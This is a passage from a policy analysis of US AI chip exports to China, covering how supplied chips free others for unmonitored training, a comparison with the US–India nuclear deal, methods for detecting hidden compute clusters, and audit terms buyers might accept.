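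Finally, the freed chips may train less efficiently. If an Ascend has half the peak speed of an H100 and reaches 30% of its peak in training, while the H100 reaches 40%, the Ascend does 37.5% as much training. Older Nvidia chips lose less efficiency because their software is better.

The table applies these corrections to the example. Apart from the share in large clusters, the inputs are illustrative.

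| Correction | Chips added to unmonitored training |
|---|---|
| None | 50,000 |
| The sale creates serving work for 10,000 chips | 40,000 |
| The company would have bought 15,000 other chips | 25,000 |
| Half the chips are in large clusters | 12,500 |
| Each chip trains 80% as fast as an H100 | 10,000 H100-equivalents |

The corrections remove four-fifths of the effect. The remaining 10,000 H100-equivalents are still enough for a 90-day run of about 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

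### H200 sales and China's total compute

The January 2026 chip rule sets conditions, but it doesn't restrict the H200 to serving models. A Chinese buyer can train on it directly, or serve models on it and free another chip for training. According to a summary by the law firm Covington (2026), the certifications about use cover only the exported chips, not those the customer already has. The debate has therefore largely been about how much the sales would add to China's total compute.

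The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a US think tank, estimates that the 50% cap would allow about 890,000 H200-class chips. According to its *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, this would raise China's total processing power by more than 250% over its projected 2026 baseline. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) puts the maximum at one million chips. An increase of this size can look huge or modest, depending on the baseline.

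| Starting figure | China's compute before the sales, H100-equivalents | Increase from 890,000 H200s |
|---|---|---|
| IAPS's projected 2026 baseline | Under 360,000 | Over 250% |
| Epoch AI's total through 2025 | About 2 million | About 45% |
| ChinaTalk's total for November 2026, including rentals | About 6 million | About 15% |

The starting figures follow from percentages that each organisation published. Epoch AI's total is about three times its median estimate of smuggled compute. IAPS's implied baseline is close to Huawei's production target for 2026, so it probably covers what China would add in a year rather than everything already installed.

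Comparing licensed chips with the number China adds in a year shows how much faster its compute would grow. For the fungibility calculation, the installed total matters more, because those are the chips that new ones can free. China has millions of chips installed, so the country as a whole probably has enough permitted work for most licensed chips to take over.

IFP estimates that without exports or smuggling, the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much of the AI compute produced in 2026 as China. If sales at the cap multiplied China's amount by 3.5, as IAPS's percentage implies, that lead would shrink to 6 to 14 times. This range is rough because the two organisations may count China's compute differently.

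BIS approved almost as many chips as IAPS estimates the cap allows, but few have reached the mainland. The H200s stored in Hong Kong free almost no other chips until someone installs them. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that US licenses were understood to allow each company up to 100,000 chips.

IAPS calculates that 100,000 H200s could in theory let DeepSeek serve more than 800 million users a month, about as many as OpenAI reports having. A developer with a full allowance could therefore move all of its serving to the new chips and free every older chip it had used for serving. The roughly 10,000 chips that several companies have received could free enough compute for a training run of about 3 × 10^25 FLOP, if the older chips were as fast as H100s and linked together.

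ByteDance and Alibaba also applied to put 1.12 million H200s in their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. BIS returned the applications without action, according to ChinaTalk. Approval would have put those chips where inspectors could visit more easily than in China. It would also have let the companies move work out of China and use the chips this freed there for training.

IAPS also worries about military use. It cites scholars who found dozens of tenders from the Chinese military for tools built on DeepSeek's models, and argues that exporters cannot control who uses the chips. Control is even harder because new chips can free older ones for military work. A cloud company could put its civilian customers on the H200s and its military customers on older chips, and all its certifications would still be true.

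Running a few military tools probably takes few chips, though, and Chinese companies already have enough for that. Extra chips matter much more for work that needs tens of thousands of them, such as a large training run, because without them a company may have to take chips away from paying customers.

### How Chinese companies divide the work

Chinese developers mostly train on Nvidia chips and are moving inference to domestic ones. A Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times says the top developers still rely on Nvidia to build their flagship models, especially for intensive early-stage training. Beijing's policy on H200 imports encourages this split.

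If the United States sold H200s for serving only, buyers would therefore free many Ascends, which are worse for training. At the 37.5% rate above, 50,000 freed Ascends would do the training work of about 19,000 H100s. Buyers might also decline such an offer, since they want Nvidia chips most for training.

New Huawei chips can have a larger effect. If the Ascend 950DTs that DeepSeek plans to install in Inner Mongolia take over serving models from Nvidia chips, DeepSeek can train on those Nvidia chips. This would free good training hardware without any American sale, so refusing to sell H200s would not prevent it. The United States could slow it only through its limits on chipmaking machines and memory.

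### Recommender systems abroad

The remote access rule's exemption for recommender systems is the closest thing in current US policy to selling chips for permitted work only. To use it, companies must file a report, which could show whether the exempt chips are used for the permitted work but not what the companies do with their other chips.

Suppose a Chinese video company rents 50,000 H100s in Johor for training and runs its recommendations on 50,000 H100s in China. The new rule requires a licence for the Johor rental. The company could swap the two jobs, running recommendations in Johor under the exemption and training in China. It would obey the rule and rent as many chips as before, but its training would move from a data centre with an independent operator to one that no outside body checks.

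The swap works only if the computing work for recommendations can move from China to Malaysia. Videos for Chinese users may load more slowly from Malaysia, and China restricts transfers of personal data abroad. Recommendations for users outside China may never have run on chips in China. If they never did, serving them from Johor frees no chips there. The chips in China might also be too old or too scattered for a large training run.

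A few tenants could still make this exemption important. DayOne runs the two largest data centres in Johor that Epoch AI tracks, and earns 69% of its revenue from one technology company with a short-form video platform. ChinaTalk says the company is probably ByteDance, whose business depends on recommendations. The export-controls analyst Chris McGuire told ChinaTalk that a broad reading of the exemption could create "a loophole you can drive a Mack truck through". He was talking about how BIS interprets the wording, but even a narrow reading would not stop a company from moving genuine recommendation work onto the supplied chips and using the chips this frees for training.

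BIS could ask companies that use the exemption which chips ran the recommendations before and what those chips run now. The answers would be hard to check in China, but a false one would at least give BIS grounds to end the exemption.

### The US–India nuclear agreement

Arms-control specialists argued about the same problem twenty years ago. In 2005 the United States agreed to open civilian nuclear trade with India, which had nuclear weapons and had never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. India would put its civilian reactors under international safeguards (inspections and accounting for nuclear material) and could then import fuel for them, but it kept eight power reactors outside the safeguards.

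Critics pointed out that imported fuel would let India save its own uranium for weapons. Inspectors could account for every imported tonne in a civilian reactor while the domestic uranium it replaced went to make plutonium. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association made this argument in Countercurrents and said such indirect help would run counter to US commitments under the treaty. *Fissile Materials in South Asia* (Mian, Nayyar and colleagues, 2006) assessed India's production capacity because of concern that its plan to separate civilian and military sites might allow a rapid expansion.

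Ashley Tellis, who supported the agreement, replied that a lack of uranium was not limiting India's arsenal. *Atoms for War* (Tellis, 2006) called the shortage temporary, since India was already upgrading its mines and mills. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2006), which published his work, the eight reactors would need about 20,000 to 29,000 tonnes of uranium over their remaining lives if India used a quarter of their cores for weapons material. Two research reactors would need about 1,000 tonnes more. Tellis considered these amounts well within India's reserves.

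Rediff reported that Kimball dismissed this as a myth. Part of the disagreement was about time. A country with plenty of uranium in the ground may still be unable to mine enough this year. Imports would then speed up its weapons programme without changing how much it could eventually build. Similarly, China may be able to make enough chips in the 2030s but cannot do so now.

Members of Congress proposed several remedies:

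- Howard Berman wanted India to join the five recognised nuclear-weapon states in halting production of weapons material before the United States supplied fuel.
- Brad Sherman and Russell Feingold proposed amendments to ensure that American help did not indirectly increase India's production rate.
- Others might require India to stop using domestic uranium for military purposes, according to an article in National Review (2006).

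Congress rejected making the US-India nuclear agreement conditional on a production halt, as the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation's *Implications of the US-India Nuclear Deal* records. Jaffer (2019), in *Indo-US Civil Nuclear Deal*, later argued that the trade was benefiting India's military programme. She worked at a research institute in Islamabad. Even evidence that more Indian uranium went to weapons would not prove that the imports caused the increase.

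Since 1992 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their export controls, has required most buyers to accept safeguards on all their nuclear facilities, not just those that use imported goods. A buyer then has no unsafeguarded reactor where it can lawfully use the uranium that imports free up. The group exempted India in 2008, so the agreement went ahead without this protection.

The comparison with chips holds where the terms cover only the supplied goods and the buyer keeps a separate stock that nobody inspects. Tellis's question also applies to chips, because freed goods matter only if the buyer was short of them for the work the supplier fears.

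The comparison with nuclear fuel is weaker in other ways. A reactor uses up its fuel, but a supplied chip can keep freeing another one for years. Chips also substitute for each other less completely than uranium from different mines does, because they differ in speed, memory and links to other chips. Inspectors can weigh nuclear material and trace it through a small number of large plants, but no international agency keeps accounts of the millions of AI chips China already has. Governments also agree far more about what counts as making weapons material than about which training runs are dangerous.

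### Terms that go beyond the new chips

A government can limit the effect in several ways. The table applies them to the company in the worked example, which began with 60,000 unmonitored chips for serving and 40,000 for training.

| Terms of sale | Unmonitored chips afterwards | Of these, free to train |
|---|---|---|
| No sale | 100,000 | 40,000 |
| Sell 50,000, audit only those | 100,000 | 90,000 |
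| Sell 50,000, audit all the company's chips | None | None |
| Sell only 10,000, audit only those | 100,000 | 50,000 |
| Sell 50,000 in exchange for 50,000 old ones | 50,000 | 40,000 |

Whole-company terms are the only option in the table that would let an auditor monitor existing training. The company could still train on 90,000 chips, but the auditor would know about it. In return for new chips, the company would have to list all its chips, including smuggled and Chinese-made ones, and open every site to the auditor. A company with smuggled hardware would want a promise that BIS would not use the list against it. The auditor would also have to search for undeclared sites, since the list might leave out the most important cluster.

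Company-wide terms also miss chips that the buyer rents. Suppose the buyer had been renting 50,000 of its serving chips from a Chinese cloud provider. After buying audited chips, it would end the rental, and the provider could lease the old chips to another developer for training, yet the buyer's own accounts would show no violation. Affiliates create a similar problem, so the terms would have to cover every company under the same ownership.

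Whole-country terms, like those in the suppliers' nuclear rule, would solve this by covering every large cluster. They would need the buyer's government to cooperate, which seems very unlikely in China for now. Bloomberg's *Huang's Nvidia comeback won't end 'malicious' US pressure, China warns* (2026) reports that Beijing has threatened countermeasures over the November rules and that the two countries' trade truce expires on 10 January. Malaysia is a more realistic place to begin because its government has announced disclosure rules.

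A government can cap supply without access to the buyer's other chips, because 10,000 supplied chips can take over at most 10,000 chips' worth of work from them. To keep the freed compute below 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, a government would limit each buyer to about 3,250 H100s in total. According to the National Law Review, the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule allowed roughly 1,700 advanced GPUs per customer per year without a licence. A buyer taking that full allowance would have reached the limit in almost two years.

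IAPS estimates that the January 2026 cap allows 890,000 chips, more than 270 times the 3,250 above, and the rule sets no separate limit for each buyer. But a tighter cap would also give the auditor fewer chips to monitor.

An exchange would keep the buyer's total compute roughly constant. The company in the example hands over 50,000 old H100s for 50,000 audited ones, and its unmonitored training capacity stays at 40,000 chips. If the old chips were A100s, the H100's predecessor, an exchange based on TPP would require about three for each new chip. BIS or an auditor would have to confirm that the old chips worked, because a buyer could otherwise hand over scrap. They would then have to destroy the chips or take them out of the country.

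Buyers would accept an exchange only if the new chips were clearly better. Trading an H100 for an H200 brings more memory but no extra TPP, and computing power is so scarce in China that few companies would give up a working chip for that. The offer would appeal more to a company with old chips and limited power, but even then Beijing might object. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Acceleration or Autonomy* describes Chinese commentary that treats the H200 as an attempt to restore dependence on American technology, and an exchange that removed Huawei chips would strengthen that suspicion. Limiting the exchange to Nvidia chips would make it easier to accept, but the buyer could still train whatever it wanted on its Huawei Ascend chips.

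## Finding clusters that nobody monitors

Export conditions that cover all of a buyer's or a country's chips work only if someone also looks for undeclared clusters. Most research on finding them concerns proposed treaties that would ban or limit large training runs. An auditor enforcing an export condition would face the same physical limits and have fewer legal powers.

### Iraq's undeclared programme

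Iraq joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969, and international inspectors regularly checked the nuclear material it declared at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. Years of these inspections failed to detect a large secret programme to enrich uranium, which inspectors with much wider powers found after the 1991 Gulf War. Part of it was at Tuwaitha, in buildings that earlier inspectors had not entered, and part was at sites they had not known about.

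The International Atomic Energy Agency responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives its inspectors more information and access in countries that accept it. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) explains that inspectors now check declared material and separately look for undeclared facilities. Under Additional Protocols, countries also declare some non-nuclear buildings, such as those next to nuclear sites.

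*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides AI verification in the same way. One task is to confirm that developers accurately described the computing they declared. The other is to confirm that known data centres have no unexplained computing time and that there are no hidden data centres. The January 2026 chip rule and the remote access rule deal almost entirely with declared sites and customers.

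### Counting chips made against chips found

One way to look for hidden clusters is to start from the factories:

unaccounted chips = chips made − chips located − chips retired

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, use figures from Epoch AI to attempt part of this count. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that owned them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.1 million to China without naming an owner, and the rest to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace all but about a million of these, but that figure is their judgement.

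It is much easier to find out who owns a chip than where it is. *How to Catch a GPU* relied on an early Epoch AI survey that located sites holding 15% of the chips. Epoch AI's *Methodology* put its coverage at 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. An earlier dataset, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), listed more than 500 systems but covered 10% to 20% of capacity.

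The table shows the balance calculated both ways. It assumes that 0.2 million of the untraced chips have been retired and applies the 46% to the older total of 20.2 million, although the world has more chips now.

| Millions of chips | Counting owners | Counting locations |
|---|---|---|
| Made | 20.2 | 20.2 |
| Traced | 15.7 | 9.3 |
| Retired | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Unaccounted for | 4.3 | 10.7 (range 4.0 to 13.9) |

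Most of these chips are probably in ordinary data centres that no researcher has listed yet. Others were never in a data centre, like the H200s that sat in Hong Kong in November 2026. The owner count would also err in the other direction by treating Megaspeed's 50,000 missing GPUs as traced, because Megaspeed bought them.

A balance of this kind cannot rule out a hidden cluster of 10,000 chips. That is 0.05% of 20.2 million, so the count of chips made, located and retired would have to be accurate to one part in 2,000. A 1% error in the production figure alone is about 200,000 chips. The balance can still put an upper bound on the number of hidden clusters. If a million chips are unaccounted for, they could fill at most 100 clusters of that size.

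The count should be much more accurate for future chips. So few companies make AI chips and their memory that a government could record each new chip before it reached a buyer. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend this over searching for data centres, partly because over 80% of data-centre power then went to work other than AI. By their count, inspectors would have to watch fewer than 20 factories. But some of the most relevant production is at SMIC, which makes Huawei's chips, and the United States has no access to SMIC's records. New records also wouldn't locate the millions of chips already sold.

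### What satellites and power records show

A computer turns nearly all its electricity into heat, and a large data centre needs a lot of outdoor equipment to remove that heat. Epoch AI looks in satellite images for cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. Together they distinguish a modern AI data centre from a warehouse or factory.

Analysts can also estimate a data center's size from its cooling equipment. Epoch AI counts the units, measures their fans and calculates how much heat they can remove. At Google's site in Omaha, seven cooling towers implied 210.5 megawatts (MW), which almost exactly matched a permit document. Epoch AI expects 80% of its estimates of computing power demand to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Mistaking the type of cooling can cause far larger errors. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI first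 mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was implausible for a building of that size.

Images can also show that an announcement is wrong. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* found inconsistencies between company statements and what was visible at both a site in the United Arab Emirates and xAI's Colossus in Memphis. Thermal images can help show whether a site is running. In an experiment described by Stanford HAI, analysts concluded from thermal satellite images that a dormant North Korean reactor was probably operating again. Neither kind of image shows what the chips are computing or who is using them.

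Electricity records can reveal a data centre in a building that looks ordinary from the outside. Most commercial buildings use much more power by day than by night, while a data centre's demand is high and nearly flat. Cryptocurrency mines, smelters and cold stores also have high, nearly flat demand. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites, with an estimated combined capacity of 10,275 MW. A flat load is therefore a reason to look at a building more closely, but it does not prove that the building is a data centre. A foreign government can seldom get the records without the utility's help.

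### The smallest cluster that outsiders can find

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 10,000 H100s draw roughly 10 MW. At Nvidia's specification of 10.2 kW for a server with eight H100s, the same number would draw nearly 13 MW, and 100,000 would draw about 130 MW. For each cluster size, the table shows what Koopmanschap and Barten say is visible and the largest training run the cluster could complete in 90 days at the rates used earlier.

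| H100s | Power | Run in 90 days | From above | In electricity records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP | Nothing distinctive | Nothing distinctive |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 3.1 × 10^24 FLOP | Cooling like that of a hospital or supermarket | Similar to a large hotel or cold store |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP | Cooling plant unusually large for the building | Visible, but similar to some factories and mines |
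| 100,000 | 130 MW | 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP | Large halls, generators and a substation | Few other customers use as much |

AI clusters become easier to spot at about 10 MW because of their cooling equipment. Cooling towers are economic only above 5 to 10 MW. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have them, compared with only 3% of smaller ones. A 10 MW AI cluster can fit into about 2,000 square metres, so a row of cooling towers beside it is unusual for a building of that size. A 1 MW cluster uses air-cooled equipment that many other buildings have.

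There are also more candidate sites at smaller sizes. Pilz and Heim estimated in 2023 that the world had 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. If a team of two spent a week at each site, visiting 1,325 sites in a year would take about 60 inspectors, and visiting 30,000 would take nearly 1,400. Even the larger count covers only buildings known to be data centres. The United States alone has millions of ordinary businesses with a load of about 0.1 MW.

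The best test of the 10 MW limit comes from a program by Joshua Clymer that classifies satellite images. It recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, which drew between 0.5 and 3.2 MW. Four misses are very little evidence, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their limit rests on this one analysis. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

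However, a program that can recognise a data centre in a picture may not be able to find one by searching a whole country. The Federation of American Scientists concentrated on sites of at least 50 to 100 MW because smaller ones may occupy existing buildings with no clear visual signature. Epoch AI says it may be missing many sites below 100 MW. It has also found that a standard Amazon design, which can hold tens of thousands of chips, has no obvious cooling fans outside.

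The detection limit therefore depends on whether an outside body already suspects a particular building. If it does, it can probably recognise an AI cluster of about 10,000 H100s. If it doesn't, and has only public sources, it may miss anything below 50 to 100 MW, or roughly 40,000 to 80,000 H100s. A cluster of 40,000 could complete a run of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. Both limits assume that the owner is not trying to hide the cluster. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 if their owners are trying to hide them.

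Many runs that matter for export policy are smaller than that. A 90-day run of 10^25 FLOP needs 3,250 H100s and about 4 MW. DePue estimates that the Chinese models in which he found traces of Blackwell chips each needed the equivalent of 1,250 to 7,500 H100s. The remote access rule applies from 758 H100s, or about 1 MW. BIS cannot enforce that threshold from the air, so it has to depend on what suppliers and data centres tell it.

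Koopmanschap and Barten compare four treaty proposals that would prohibit training above a fixed size. Two set the limit at 10^27 FLOP, which would take 325,000 H100s running for 90 days, a cluster that would be hard to miss. A third sets it at 10^25. The strictest, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), sets it at 10^24, which 325 H100s could reach in the same time.

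A government has to decide how much of this uncertainty it can accept. War on the Rocks describes the negotiations on a nuclear test ban, when seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. Washington and Moscow disagreed about how many inspections were needed to resolve doubtful cases, and each side's number was a political judgement about tolerable risk. The treaty they signed in 1963 did not ban underground tests.

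### Documents, suppliers and people

Large projects leave public records that can help analysts find them. Epoch AI often learns the number and size of a site's backup generators from air-quality permits, and has found other sites through contractors' publicity and grid operators' announcements. RCR Wireless' *China aims to deploy 115,000 Nvidia AI GPUs* reports that in 2025 Bloomberg used investment plans and tender documents to find Chinese companies that hoped to install about 115,000 Nvidia H100s and H200s in western China. About 70% of the computing power was intended for a single compound. These documents are weaker evidence than delivery records because they show only what the companies wanted to install, but analysts could use them to decide where to look with satellites.

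Equipment suppliers could provide similar leads. Makers of large chillers, transformers and generators know where they delivered them, and few customers need enough for a 100 MW site. Delivery records work less well for finding 1 MW sites, because hospitals and hotels buy the same equipment.

A government can do much more than an outsider to find clusters on its own territory. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes that each country require reports of every cluster larger than 16 H100s, search chip distributors' sales records and interview technicians who build data centres. It predicts that countries would locate their large data centres within days or weeks. It also says it would be a significant challenge to convince a rival that no secret project remains.

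People who work on a cluster can reveal things that aren't visible from outside. Baker and colleagues therefore make whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence central to their scheme, and treat satellite images as a less robust supplement. Whistleblower programmes need no new technology, but their effectiveness depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. They too work better on large projects. If each person independently has a 1% chance of reporting a site in a given year, the chance of at least one report that year is 87% with 200 people and 18% with 20.

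Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, suggests rewarding people who report secret clusters, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission rewards its informants. The Commission gives them 10% to 30% of the penalties collected and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. Informants in authoritarian countries would also need protection, and Scher proposes offering asylum to informants and their families.

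A tip is most useful if an inspector can follow it up. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its members the right to demand a short-notice inspection of any facility in another member country, which cannot refuse, though no member has ever demanded one. BIS has no comparable right, so if it learned of an undeclared cluster in China, it could do little more than withhold further chips or publish what it knew.

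### Malaysia's disclosure plan

Malaysia could test how much a host government can find out about the data centres in its country. On 12 November 2026 its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said data centres would have to disclose their operators, locations, electricity use and the number of GPUs they import. Malaysia had approved 117 data-centre projects, of which 55 were operating, according to The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure*. The Business Times' *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia’s data centres towards American giants* reports that the projects with a secured electricity supply total 12.3 gigawatts. A tenth of that power could run almost a million H100s.

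On 1 December Johari told Parliament that "we do not even know who is importing these chips" and that he had asked the United States for a list, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. His ministry also lacked details of operators' Chinese customers. An operator that only rents out space and power may not have those details either.

The plan has narrowed since he announced it. The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* reports that it will cover only GPUs subject to US export controls. Operators would not have to declare weaker Nvidia chips, and it is unclear whether they would have to declare Huawei's, since Washington claims its rules cover those too. The government expects to put a data-centre bill before Parliament in 2027, so the duty may not take effect for some time.

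Comparing chip imports with power use would expose large discrepancies. A site that declared 5,000 H100s should draw about 6 MW when busy. If it drew 1 MW, the chips might be idle, still in boxes or in another country. If it drew 15 MW, it would probably contain other equipment. Smaller gaps would mean little, because newer chips do more computing per watt and a site's workload varies. According to Tom's Hardware, it is virtually impossible to work out the number of chips from power use alone, and Johari did not say whether operators would have to give chip models and serial numbers.

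Customs records could help trace chips that have left the country. Johari said that some tenants had imported GPUs and later re-exported them, but Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* reports that he had not yet seen documents proving it. Officials planned to examine shipping manifests and export declarations, but these may not expose smugglers, who are unlikely to describe their cargo honestly.

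Disclosure would help most with lawful rented clusters, where the owner has no reason to conceal the building. It would let auditors visit many of these sites that are now unlisted. It would help less with deliberately hidden clusters, unless officials also searched the electricity records of customers that had declared no data centre.

### Training spread over several sites

The size limits assume that a developer trains a model in one place. If several sites can train the same model together, each needs only a share of the chips. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a run that needs 100,000 H100s, split among 20 sites with 5,000 each. The whole run would draw about 120 MW, but each site would draw only 6 MW, about as much as 5,500 American homes.

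Splitting a training run between cities is difficult because links between cities are much slower than links within a building. Developers can reduce the traffic by letting each site train longer on its own share of the data before it exchanges results. This usually makes training somewhat less efficient. Scher and Thiergart argue that a government determined to break an agreement would accept even a 30% higher cost.

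Google has already trained its Gemini models across several large data centres linked by a private network. Public training runs on small, scattered clusters have used far less compute. In late 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) on chips across three continents. The run used about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, so a run of 10^26 FLOP would be more than 1,600 times larger. This gap makes a large secret run on scattered clusters unlikely for now, though it is weak evidence about what a state could do with good network links and its own engineers.

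Splitting a training run across sites also creates more opportunities for discovery. If each site has a 10% chance of being discovered in a year, the chance that at least one of 20 is discovered is 88%. Barnett (2026) suggests in *The Closing Window* that internet providers could look for the data transfers that such training requires, though he expects that a competent adversary might defeat this. Tracking chips from the factory avoids much of the problem, because it can reveal that chips are missing whether they end up in a cluster of 5,000 or 100,000.

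### The falling compute needed for a given capability

Better algorithms let developers train an equally capable model with fewer operations. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. How long outside detection remains useful depends heavily on where in that range the true rate lies.

The amount of computing that chips do with the same electricity also grows about 1.6 times a year, according to Scher and Thiergart. According to Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, that data centre had the equivalent of 199,000 H100s on 237 MW of electricity demand for computing in September 2026, and is projected to have 904,000 on 395 MW two years later. That is 2.7 times as much computing per megawatt, or about 1.65 times a year. At the later ratio, a 10 MW site would hold the equivalent of nearly 23,000 H100s.

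The table shows the estimated time for a run to shrink enough for a 10 MW cluster to complete it in 90 days. The starting point is 10,000 H100s at 10 MW.

| Compute needed today | Algorithms improve 3-fold a year | The same, with chips improving 1.6-fold | Algorithms improve 60-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 13 months | 9 months | 3.5 months |
| 10^27 FLOP | 38 months | 27 months | 10 months |

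Restricting the research behind these improvements would be harder than finding clusters. Scher cites an analysis of the algorithmic innovations used in two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. It found that developers had produced about half of these innovations with less computing capacity than eight H100s. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

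### Why frontier runs are still easy to see

The most advanced developers have kept building larger clusters despite these gains. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that the performance of the leading systems doubled every nine months between 2019 and 2025, when the largest passed 100,000 chips. By July 2026, the largest site, Colossus 2, had the equivalent of 1.475 million H100s, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* projected in 2025 that the largest training run two years later would use the equivalent of about 2.5 million H100s.

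A cluster of 10,000 H100s was a tenth the size of a leading system in early 2025 and is less than 1% the size of Colossus 2. Better algorithms would improve the models trained on a small hidden cluster, but whoever has the most compute can use the same algorithms to train a still more capable model. A developer confined to the hidden cluster would therefore probably fall further behind the frontier.

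Which of these trends matters more depends on what the government fears. If it fears a rival overtaking the best American models, the clusters it needs to find are growing and will remain visible. If it fears a fixed capability, such as help with designing a biological weapon, the compute required keeps falling, so satellites will become less useful each year. Export conditions meant to prevent the spread of such a capability need reliable records of chips from the day they leave the factory, because once a 10 MW cluster is large enough to train a dangerous model, an outside search may no longer find the clusters that matter.

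## Designing terms that buyers will accept

Outside searches can easily miss a cluster large enough for a 10^25 FLOP run, so a government that wants to observe such training depends largely on buyers choosing monitored chips. It can encourage them by making those chips more attractive or the monitoring less burdensome. Most of the evidence about buyers comes from bans, so the calculations below give rough magnitudes, not forecasts.

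### Better chips, sooner and cheaper

Early delivery is probably the cheapest incentive. Some buyers turn to smugglers or foreign data centres because they do not want to wait. At a rent of $2 per chip per hour, 10,000 chips that arrive three months early can earn about $43 million, far more than location checks would cost. The government pays nothing, but another customer has to wait longer. That customer would probably be foreign, since the January 2026 chip rule protects American orders from delay and a new rule would likely do the same. Early delivery also loses its value as an incentive once chips are plentiful.

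Offering newer chips to buyers who accept inspections makes rival makers' chips and smuggled older ones less attractive. A buyer who refused inspections would need about 2.5 H100s to match each Blackwell chip, and more space and electricity. But a buyer who cheats would have better hardware to cheat with, and each new chip can free up more old ones for other uses. President Trump ruled out this incentive for China on 20 November 2026, when he said he wanted only "older chips" sold there, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). The United States can still offer it to other countries. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommended using chips as leverage and treating partners such as India, Israel and Poland more favourably than the AI Diffusion Rule did.

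A lower price would offset the cost of compliance, but current US policy raises the price for Chinese buyers. FDD's *Rolling Back Export Controls, U.S. Offers China Powerful AI Chips* (2025) describes the US government's 25% share of approved chip sales to China. On an H200 priced at $30,000, that share is $7,500. If Washington returned the money in yearly instalments to buyers that passed their audits, a buyer of 10,000 chips would have $75 million at stake after delivery. The US Treasury would lose the same amount. The buyer's own government could also cancel out the refund, and FDD notes that Beijing reportedly planned to exclude the approved chips from its subsidy programmes.

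Some countries may want AI services more than chips. CNAS (2025) recommended giving them access to useful AI applications, partly to reduce their demand for frontier compute of their own. This would leave fewer clusters to audit, but it would not help a company whose business is training models.

### Audits that are easier to accept

A developer may avoid an audited data centre because inspectors could learn its methods or its customers' names. The terms can limit this exposure by keeping job records on site. Each day the operator would send the auditor only a digital fingerprint of the records, a short number that would no longer match if anyone later edited them. Months later the auditor would choose some days at random, read those days' records at the data centre and check that they still matched the fingerprints.

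The auditor would report to BIS only total chip-hours, large training runs and breaches. The terms should also forbid BIS from using the information in trade talks or passing it to the buyer's American competitors. The drawback of limiting the reports is that BIS could not search the raw records for something the auditor had overlooked.

Paperwork is a bigger problem for small buyers, who may go to an unlicensed dealer just to avoid a slow application. Duties that rise with cluster size would spare them most of it. For example:

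- Below 758 H100s, the owner would register its name, address and serial numbers.
- From 758 to 3,250, it would also report its tenants.
- Above 3,250, which is enough for a run of 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, it would declare training runs and admit inspectors.

BIS should set these boundaries in aggregate TPP, so that owners of newer chips reach them with fewer units. According to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*, the remote access rule's threshold is 758 H100s, or about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips. BIS would also have to combine the TPP of linked sites and commonly owned companies, or buyers would split their orders to stay below the boundaries.

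The boundaries will also go out of date as algorithms improve. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) suggests adjusting compute thresholds when a model reaches a given level of performance with less compute than before. But a buyer will be wary of a threshold that officials can lower at any time. A contract could state the adjustment formula in advance and apply new boundaries only to new orders, although the stricter duties would then not cover older clusters.

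### Renewal and penalties

Foreign buyers have good reason to doubt that American terms will last. In June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled the models for everyone. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) point out in *Sovereign by necessity?* that businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning or any contractual remedy.

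That directive covered models, and a chip keeps working after its export licence ends. Still, a company deciding whether to open its records will wonder how long it would keep getting chips in return. Trump added to the uncertainty in November by saying he would not allow US companies to build data centres abroad, WGCU reports. Four days earlier, his administration had published a rule exempting those companies from new licences in five countries.

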